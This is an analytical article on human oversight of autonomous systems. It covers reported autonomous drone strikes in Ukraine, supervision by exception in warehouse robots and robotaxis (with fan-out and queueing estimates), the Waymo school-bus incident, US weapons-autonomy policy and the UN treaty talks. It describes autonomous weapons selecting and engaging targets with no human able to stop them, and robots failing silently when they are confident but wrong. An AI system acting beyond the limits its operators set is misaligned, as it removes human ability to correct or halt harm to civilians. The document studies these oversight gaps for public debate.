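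Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. Kokhanovskyy said that operators later flew other drones to the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. If the area had been quiet beforehand, it is reasonable to infer that the autonomous drones hit them, but other weapons were in use along the front.

UNITED24 Media called Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence for the killings, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths, while ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented them as the manufacturer's assertion. ntv's wording is more accurate, since a drone maker cannot independently confirm its own story. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a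 battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

Even if the account is true, it is little evidence of whether software can tell soldiers from civilians, because the drones had instructions to destroy everything they found. The safeguard was the choice of area, and its value depended on whether any civilians were still there.

The Ukrainian defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. Ukrainian soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) say people still decide whether to attack. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets by itself in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

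### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured that day. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August, the *New York Times* reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them.

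Meduza and The Insider both summarise the newspaper's evidence, which varies in strength:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| A drone attack killed three civilians | News reports and photographs of the aftermath |
| Drones of this type carried a camera and a small computer but no antenna for an operator's commands | Ukrainian investigators; reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones |
| The group of about six drones sent no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators and officials |
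| The software could recognise certain types of target, reportedly including propane tanks | Ukrainian experts who read files on the computer |
| Operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and it chose the final target itself | Inference from the other findings |

Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the computers in the reporters' photographs were its products and said it does not sell them in Russia. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

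The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It does not prove that the drone chose a target, because a missile flying to a fixed point doesn't need an operator's commands either. The computer files are stronger evidence, but the experts who described them work for one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. The evidence for autonomy is considerably better here than at Bakhmut, where there is no known wreckage.

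According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded. The deaths therefore do not seem to have resulted from the software mistaking people for propane tanks. An operator with live video might have avoided the building or called off the attack. But a working link would have protected civilians only if the operator had wanted to spare them, and the operators had already chosen a petrol station in a city, where a drone that reached the propane tanks might have killed more people.

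### The argument from military necessity

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and operating drones near the front is dangerous. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week and that front-line units are at only 50% to 60% of full strength. Fedorov wanted to remove drone operators from the battlefield and eventually reach full autonomy. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold.

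On this view, requiring a live link would give Russia a simple way to defeat Ukrainian drones, and Ukrainians would die as a result. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". His prediction may be correct, but it does not show that every such means is justified.

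The argument is strongest for defence against incoming drones. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to destroy them without human approval for each one. As with missile defence, waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than an occasional mistaken interception.

The case for letting a robot act without its supervisor is weaker for attacks on people. Danger to operators is a reason to move them away from the front, but they can sometimes keep control from a distance. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. This needed a working link, but it shows that an army can take its soldiers out of danger without giving a machine the decision to kill. Remote control still doesn't solve the shortage of operators.

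### Should a weapon abort without supervision?

Critics want a weapon to stop if nobody can supervise it. The ICRC calls for effective human supervision and timely deactivation of any autonomous weapon that remains legal, and for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself where necessary. A weapon that can only be deactivated by command does not meet this standard if jamming blocks the command.

Accountability is another reason to abort. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argued that once jamming cuts off a drone, only the choices made before launch count in assigning blame. Its operators may have chosen a type of target without seeing what the drone hits, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone intended a particular death. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that such an attack may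 leave no video or operator's log. Any record stored on the drone is likely to be lost in the explosion.

Carey replies that commanders remain responsible and that a record of the limits they set would make their decisions easier to judge. Such a record could show that a commander sent a drone into a crowded area. It would be less useful if the area was empty at launch and a family arrived ten minutes later.

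The main objection to aborting is that an enemy could then stop an attack by jamming the link, without having to shoot the drone down. The cost of aborting can be roughly estimated with mostly invented numbers. If jamming cuts the link to 60% of drones before they attack, an army that wants 100 attacks must launch 250 drones when those without a link abort, but only 100 when they continue. At $400 each, the price The Cipher Brief gives for the cheapest attack drones, the extra 150 cost $60,000. If losing supervision makes a drone 5 percentage points more likely to hit the wrong target, aborting prevents three wrongful attacks out of the 60 that would have gone ahead without a link, at a cost of $20,000 each.

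Few people would consider that too much to save a civilian's life. For Ukraine, though, trained operators are scarcer, and they would have to make two and a half times as many flights and might come under attack during each one. Aborted drones can also leave explosives on the ground, so an army that adopts this rule has to make the warhead safe as well as stop the attack.

A compromise is to let a drone that loses its link finish its attack, within a short time limit, if it has already locked on to a target that a person chose. A drone that is still searching for a target would have to abort. The ICRC does not classify a weapon as autonomous just because it locks on to a target that a person has chosen. The rule would permit most of the drones that now finish their attacks alone. It would have ruled out the test near Bakhmut, because those drones had no link and no person had chosen their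 individual targets.

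## Warehouse and delivery robots that call a person for help

A lost link matters less for a robot arm that sorts parcels, because the arm can stop and wait. Logistics companies rely on this to let one person look after many robots. Under this arrangement, called supervision by exception, the robots work on their own and nobody watches them continuously. When a robot gets stuck or has low confidence in its next action, it stops and calls a remote supervisor, who views its camera feeds and either answers a narrow question or guides it past the problem.

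Supervision by exception differs from the similarly named "management by exception", the researchers' term for a veto, in which the robot announces every action of a certain kind. Under supervision by exception, the robot announces only the actions it is unsure about, so its software decides when a human is in the loop and when the human is out of it.

Demaitre (2019), in *Human in the loop key to unstructured operations, says Cognicept*, interviewed the head of a Singapore company that answered calls for help from mobile robots. Often a robot had lost track of its position, and an operator matched its sensor readings to the map. Other robots had shut down after an unexpected movement, such as hitting a shoe too low for the laser to detect. The operator could unlock these remotely, but if a robot had tipped over, the operator first checked all the sensor data and alerted someone on site.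 Operators could not solve some problems remotely, and had to call a hotel's staff when a drunken wedding guest dragged a robot down a corridor.

### One failed pick

Plus One Robotics, an American company, supplies vision software for robot arms that pick parcels for carriers such as UPS and FedEx. Robotics 24/7 described its methods in April 2024. Suppose two grey bags overlap in the pile in front of an arm:

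1. While the arm is putting down the previous parcel, a fixed camera photographs the pile and the software looks for the next parcel.
2. The software cannot tell where one bag ends and the other begins. Its confidence falls below a set threshold, so the arm stops and the software calls for help.
3. A remote supervisor, whom the company calls a crew chief, sees the robot's view and tells it which parcel to pick. This usually takes about six seconds.
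4. The arm picks up the bag and puts it down. A second camera checks its position and whether the arm has picked up two parcels by accident.
5. The company stores the image and the answer, and may use them to train the next version of the software.

Plus One deliberately leaves some answers out of the training. If a box bursts, for example, the arm should not learn to pick up the loose contents one by one, because the sorting machines further along can handle only parcels.

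### What the company reports

Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* gives figures for 60 robots at five customers. Remote staff intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks (1.52%). They responded in 2 to 5 seconds, and each intervention stopped the robot for 5 to 10 seconds. The company says its staff can solve more than 98% of problems remotely.

Plus One sells this service, so the figures need some care. Even if remote staff solve 98% of problems, the other 2% would require about 76,000 on-site visits, or one for every 3,300 picks. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour would need a visit every five and a half hours. Plus One accepts that warehouses will almost always need some local staff.

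Plus One estimates that 300,000 interventions cost $15 million with local staff and $750,000 with remote staff, a saving of $47.50 per intervention. At that rate, 3.8 million interventions would have saved about $180 million, but the company reports that customers in its sample saved nearly $5 million in 2023. The two estimates must use different assumptions, which the company does not explain.

The argument about speed is more convincing. Plus One uses the example of a 500,000-square-foot warehouse, which would be about 215 metres across if it were square. Walking across it to reach a robot would take two and a half minutes, while a remote person could restart the robot in ten seconds.

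### How many robots one person can help

The number of robots that one person can supervise effectively at the same time is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The formula is:

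fan-out = NT / IT + 1

While one robot works alone, the person has time to help NT/IT others, and the robot itself makes one more. Suppose a parcel robot makes 600 picks an hour and asks for help with 1.52% of them. It calls about nine times an hour, or once every 395 seconds. If each call takes 10 seconds, the fan-out is:

395 / 10 + 1 ≈ 40 robots

The interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and expressing the plan as a command. Olsen and Goodrich expected understanding the situation to limit fan-out most, and to take longer as the number of robots grows. A crew chief who only has to point at a parcel avoids much of this work, but someone guiding a delivery robot around roadworks has to work out where it is and what lies beyond the camera's view.

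The formula gives an ideal upper limit. It assumes that the robots are alike and independent, and that no robot has to wait while the person helps another. A designer can raise the neglect time just by making the robot slower, which increases fan-out without getting more work done.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time (WT):

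fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each parcel robot waits 10 seconds before the person can attend to it, the estimate falls from 40 robots to about 21.

They measured how long drones waited for attention in their four-drone experiment. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one or had not noticed that it needed attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the calm sessions and 72% in the busy ones. Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% with the veto design and by up to 67% with the others, though these percentages are rough because the groups were small.

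A robot that calls for help removes much of this delay because the person does not have to discover the problem. This is the main advantage of supervision by exception, but it applies only to problems the robot detects.

Erik Nieves, the head of Plus One, told Robotics 24/7 that interventions were unlikely to get much shorter than six seconds, so the robots would have to call less often to raise fan-out further. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduced failed picks by 20% in a test of over 2 million picks on Amazon robots. If calls fell by the same proportion in the example, the original formula would give a fan-out of about 50 instead of 40.

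### Waiting in a queue

Fan-out does not show how long a robot waits for help. A simple model from queueing theory does. It assumes that calls arrive at random, that the time needed to answer them also varies at random around an average, and that one person answers them in order. If N robots each call r times per second and an average call takes s seconds, the person is busy for this share of the time:

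u = N·r·s

The average wait before the person starts on a call is:

u·s / (1 − u)

With 600 picks an hour, a call rate of 1.52% and 10 seconds per call, each robot uses 2.5% of a person's time. The results for different fleets are:

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 51% | 10 seconds |
| 27 | 68% | 22 seconds |
| 35 | 89% | 78 seconds |
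| 39 | 99% | 14 minutes |

Going from 20 robots to 35 increases the work by three quarters but makes the wait almost eight times as long. With 40 robots, calls arrive faster than the person can answer them. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit this fleet to 27 robots.

The model overestimates the longest waits because its call rate stays the same however many robots are already waiting, when in fact a stopped robot makes no new calls. Correcting for this gives an average wait of about 8 seconds with 20 robots and 29 seconds with 35.

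The assumed picking speed may be too low. Nieves said that Plus One's robots have to make at least 25 picks a minute, or 1,500 an hour. With the same call rate and six seconds per call, each robot would use 3.8% of a person's time. Twenty robots would keep the person busy 76% of the time and would wait an average of 19 seconds for help. A person taking all the calls alone could supervise only about 10 robots while keeping the average wait under 4 seconds.

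Sharing robots between operators can shorten the wait. In the slower example, if two people each look after their own 20 robots, the average wait is 10 seconds. If they share all 40 and the next free person takes each call, it falls to about 3.5 seconds, because a robot no longer has to wait for one person while the other is idle.

### When many robots call at once

The model also assumes that robots call for help independently of one another. In practice, many robots can meet the same problem at once, for example when a familiar product arrives in new promotional packaging, as Nieves notes. If all 20 robots in the slower example called at the same moment, the last would wait 190 seconds, even though the person is busy only half the time on average.

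Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, but a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion.

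Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the taxis' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". It is reasonable for one car to stop and call for help, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city. Some of the taxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

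Software could group similar requests so that one answer serves many robots. For example, a person could confirm once that the signals in a district are out. This would shorten the queue, but one wrong answer could mislead the whole fleet.

### Robots per person in practice

Few companies publish how many robots each person looks after, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. There were probably fewer cars on the road per agent, because some would have been charging or parked. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took about 1.8 minutes of agents' time, including time spent waiting for requests.

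Waymo's agents answer questions from whichever car calls next rather than watching the cars, and a car can reject their advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. A car that has worked out the answer may go ahead without permission, so these requests are not approval gates.

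All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Without that number, a high ratio of vehicles to staff could mean either that the vehicles rarely need help or that they wait a long time for it.

Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck asks for help in situations such as an unusual road closure. The remote specialist can only give advice, not steer. Unlike a warehouse arm, a truck on a motorway cannot safely stop where it is, so if nobody answers, it has to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling off the road. Aurora did not disclose how many trucks each specialist supports. It began driverless runs in May 2025, but a couple of weeks later the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer to return to the cab, according to Transport Topics'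 *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Aurora now plans to have 200 trucks without an observer by the end of 2026.

Serve Robotics had 2,000 pavement delivery robots in 20 cities at the end of 2025 (Serve Robotics, 2026). BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that the company discloses neither how often the robots need help nor how many each supervisor handles. The number per supervisor matters a great deal to the business because it affects staffing. If all 2,000 robots were working, Serve would need 200 supervisors on duty at 10 robots each, but 50 at 40 robots each.

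*FleetScape* (2026) applied a version of the fan-out formula to pilots supervising simulated inspections by drones. The pilots took about 51 seconds to replan a route, and the formula gave a fan-out of about 10 drones per pilot. Delivery drones may need help more or less often, so this number does not directly apply to them.

The same kind of robot can need more or less help depending on its task. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed while it learned four tasks. Ten such robots would take up an average of 8.5% of an operator's time on the task that needed the least help and 31% on the one that needed the most. The researchers warned that these averages do not set an upper limit on how many robots might call at once or how long they might wait.

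Operators may sometimes be able to handle two calls at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people who helped automated vehicles past roadworks were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one. But they were alert and rested, so the result may not apply to operators on long shifts, such as Aurora's specialists, who work 12 hours. May Mobility, another company that replied to Markey, gives its remote staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

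Robots that rely on people on site for help can take up more of their time than expected. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes a simulation in which hospital porters also helped delivery robots. On a normalised scale, one robot needed about 29 minutes of help a day and four needed nearly 100. Once the researchers scheduled this help, every fleet they tested had more late deliveries than the porters had without robots. With two robots, the share of late deliveries rose by 0.37 percentage points overall and by 0.82 points for urgent ones.

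*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from another simulation. Adding robots or making them faster widened the gap in service between robots and human porters. Letting robots deliver goods without staff there to receive them halved the gap. A company that wants to save labour should therefore reduce the help needed per delivery before it buys more robots.

### The robot that does not call

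A serious weakness of supervision by exception is that a robot never calls for help when it is confident but wrong. It may pick up two parcels instead of one, report a success and carry on, so even a skilled and attentive supervisor doesn't see the mistake.

The designer can make the robot call more often by raising its confidence threshold. The table shows invented results for 10,000 picks at 600 picks an hour and 10 seconds per call:

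| Threshold | Calls | Wrong picks without a call | Share of a person's time per robot | Robots per person at 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 152 | 30 | 2.5% | 27 |
| Medium | 400 | 18 | 6.7% | 10 |
| High | 1,000 | 12 | 16.7% | 4 |

A higher threshold catches more errors, but most of the extra calls are false alarms, and each person can look after fewer robots. Some errors remain even at the high threshold because the robot assigns them very high confidence. The table also shows that a company could raise its fan-out from 4 to 27 without improving its robots, by lowering the threshold so that they call less often. A falling call rate is therefore good news only if undetected errors are not rising.

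*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), a paper from Amazon, describes software that predicts whether a robot's pick will succeed. If a pick fails but leaves the item undamaged in its container, the robot can try again at little cost. Dropping the item, damaging it or picking up several at once can be very expensive. The new software made 9% fewer false predictions of success than Amazon's earlier method. The researchers estimated that it could reduce dropped items by 41% but multiple picks by only 2%. This suggests that multiple picks are hard to predict, so a robot also needs a way to detect them afterwards.

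Plus One uses a second camera to check the result of a pick. This works because the check does not depend on how confident the robot was. If the camera detects two parcels where there should be one, the arm can take one back and put it down again later. In a system for DHL, the conveyor instead runs backwards and drops both parcels into a reject bin for an employee to sort out.

Damage is harder for software to detect. For *Stow* (2025), people reviewed 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot to put items into fabric storage bins. Software that tracked the items could label failed insertions and items that fell on the floor, but the reviewers also looked for damage to the item or to others already in the bin. A company could review a random sample of picks in the same way. If it checked 1% of the picks that the robot recorded as successful, it would catch very few errors in time, but it could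 estimate how common they are.

A mobile robot can measure good progress while following a route that won't reach its target. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that gets closer to its target while driving into a dead end. In their experiments, people watching the robot frequently noticed such problems before the robot detected them. Under supervision by exception, nobody is watching, so the robot calls for help only after it gets stuck.

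### A wrong answer about a school bus

The person helping a robot can also answer incorrectly, even when the robot asks the right question. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four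 of them before the Waymo car, and there were no crashes.

The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published these preliminary findings in March. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bus was standing still and Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds to its American centres. Once a vehicle has stopped, how long it waits for a free person and how well that person judges the situation usually matter more than a fraction of a second of delay.

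Markey's office also argued that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The claim may hold when a car's sensors provide evidence against the advice, such as a cyclist in the path an agent suggests. But the Waymo car sent its query about the bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

In this case, a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car for about a minute, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child. The software could therefore accept a "yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm a "no" before the car moves. The second agent should see a different camera view and should not see the first agent's answer, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

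## What the law requires

Companies can choose to add human checks, but some supervision is compulsory. Government rules set minimum standards for certain weapons, machines and aircraft, though they do not always require a human in the loop. No treaty requires a person to approve, or even watch, each attack by an autonomous weapon, although the general laws of war apply to its use.

### Three categories of weapon

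The main US rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is military policy and not an act of Congress, so the department can rewrite it without a vote. It sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do. The loop terms in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress:

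| Category | What the weapon does | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can end the engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it | Out of the loop |

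A weapon is semi-autonomous only if the operator has picked its targets precisely enough. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. In the piracy example, a robot sent to attack three boats the commander had picked out would be semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any pirate boat in the area would be autonomous.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. To do so, the drones would have to determine whether each tank had belonged to the formation, which is close to selecting targets themselves. The cautious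 solution is to make the drones request new orders.

A weapon's category also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's head, cited by Just Security, an operator still decides whether to attack. An army can therefore use such a drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. But if the weapon also has a mode in which it is meant to select targets itself, the directive treats it as autonomous, even if crews rarely use that mode.

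### Judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not involve manual control. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. A commander could exercise judgment before launch, for instance by confirming that an area contains only enemy radars and sending an autonomous weapon there for half an hour.

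A US government paper from 2018 defended the flexible word "appropriate", because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, since a ship's gun facing missiles and a drone over a town need different supervision. But a flexible standard is hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version of the directive nor the 2012 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. A commander who only glanced at a map could claim to have met the standard, just like one who studied the area for an hour.

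The 2023 version also replaced "shall" with "will" in this requirement. Human Rights Watch considered "will" weaker, but a Pentagon official told campaigners that the department was only following its style guide.

Before the armed forces can field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires officials to verify that the weapon's controls, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. If operators in a trial approved most of the wrong targets they were presented with, officials would have good reason to refuse approval.

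### Ending an attack

A weapon must finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it has to end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. For example, a commander might give a drone 30 minutes to find and destroy a radar in a certain valley. If the time runs out, the drone can signal its operator for an extension, but if jamming blocks the reply, it has to stop.

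However, under the directive, a lost link alone is not a reason to stop. The same drone could lose contact after 5 minutes and still attack after 25, because it would be within its limits.

Under the stricter definition of an operator-supervised weapon, operators must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming and poor communications, so a weapon probably isn't operator-supervised if an enemy can jam its radio and leave operators unable to stop it. A ship's gun wired to a switch in the control room meets this requirement more easily than a distant drone.

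The directive also requires the operator's controls to make clear, for example, which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Controls like these might have warned the officer in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

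But the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to veto an action. A clearly labelled stop button could meet all these requirements even if the operator had only two seconds to press it. Reviewers could then reject the weapon only on the vaguer ground that it does not allow enough human judgment.

The testing rules suit missions planned as state machines. The Pentagon's test office can order extra tests for each new or revised operating state. A change in how the weapon moves between states, such as removing an approval gate, may require new tests of the whole system.

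### Weapons that escape senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before the armed forces field it. Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or overwhelming attacks;
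- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody on board;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, for example by disabling electronics.

The last three exempt groups may target only equipment, so a weapon that selects people as targets by itself needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it because of an urgent military need. The exemptions cover many air and missile defences, where waiting for approval could be fatal. These weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements.

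Some machines fall outside the directive altogether, including unarmed robots and mines, although the ICRC classes mines as autonomous weapons.

It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or any such weapon had received a waiver. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify it of every waiver and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

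### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

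The memorandum does not specify when a person must approve an attack. It requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how it works and what results it has, and correct problems when needed. A human on the loop could provide this control. An officer who reviews a wrongful attack afterwards and changes the software could also provide it, but this would not prevent the harm from that attack.

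Under the memorandum, no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. In mid-August, its public list of directives, *DoW Issuances* (for Department of War, the department's second name since 2025), still showed the January 2023 version. That version applies until the department issues a new one.

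A Pentagon memo on AI in January does not seem to have repealed the requirement for human judgment, because the directive containing it was still on the department's list seven months later. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), however, argued that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement. The memo may still show what the department's leaders want from the new version of the directive.

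### The defence bills in Congress

Congress could put stricter rules into law, which the department could not then rewrite by itself. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists its main requirements. The weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
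- include ways to intervene or end an action;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that make manual control possible;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

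The bill goes further than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. It would still not require a human in the loop, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, does not describe what that judgment would look like.

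The requirement for target records could be especially useful. After a wrongful attack, investigators could check whether the software had misidentified the target or an operator had chosen the wrong one. A drone that explodes on impact would have to transmit its records first, which jamming could prevent.

The House version was less demanding. According to Liang, it directed the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but left the details to the department.

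Neither version had become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each published a version and still disagreed on some points. The June requirements will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the bill that both chambers pass and the president signs.

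### Meaningful human control

Many advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons instead use the phrase "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token supervision, such as an operator who approves every target after a second's glance. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve such control over the use of force, including the limits and supervision described earlier.

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. On a strict view, a person must approve each target or at least be able to stop each attack. On a looser view, such as Wood's, a weapon can remain under meaningful control with nobody approving or supervising its attacks, if it carries out its user's intentions. A commander who sends a drone to attack any tank in an empty valley for 20 minutes would lack meaningful control on the strict view but might have it on the looser one.

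The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control" because "control" suggests that someone operates the weapon by hand throughout the attack, while a commander can exercise judgment beforehand. American officials also argue that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and so reduce harm to civilians. If they are right, a rule requiring manual control could lead to more civilian deaths in some situations. But the argument depends on the weapon and the conditions, and it is weak for a weapon that nobody has tested in areas where civilians are present.

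Other militaries use different phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's rules on military AI call for "appropriate human oversight", but its wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

Phrases such as "meaningful human control" leave most practical questions open. Two countries could both promise meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a jammed drone must abort. A treaty that specified whether it must would change how weapons behave more than one that only settled which phrase to use.

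### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Most governments at the conference argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that make targeting decisions, according to the legal news service Jurist. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

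At UN talks, Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections. The United States favoured voluntary standards. The ABC News report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that both countries are leading developers of such weapons and want fewer restrictions.

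Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia argues. Deliberately attacking civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine picks the target. But the general rules do not specify how long a weapon may search without supervision or what it must do if it loses contact with its operator. Armies therefore answer these questions differently, and an investigator has no specific standard to apply after a wrongful attack.

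Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night of the talks. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Part of this account of the closed talks relies on what delegates said in the corridors, but the other reports agree about the result.

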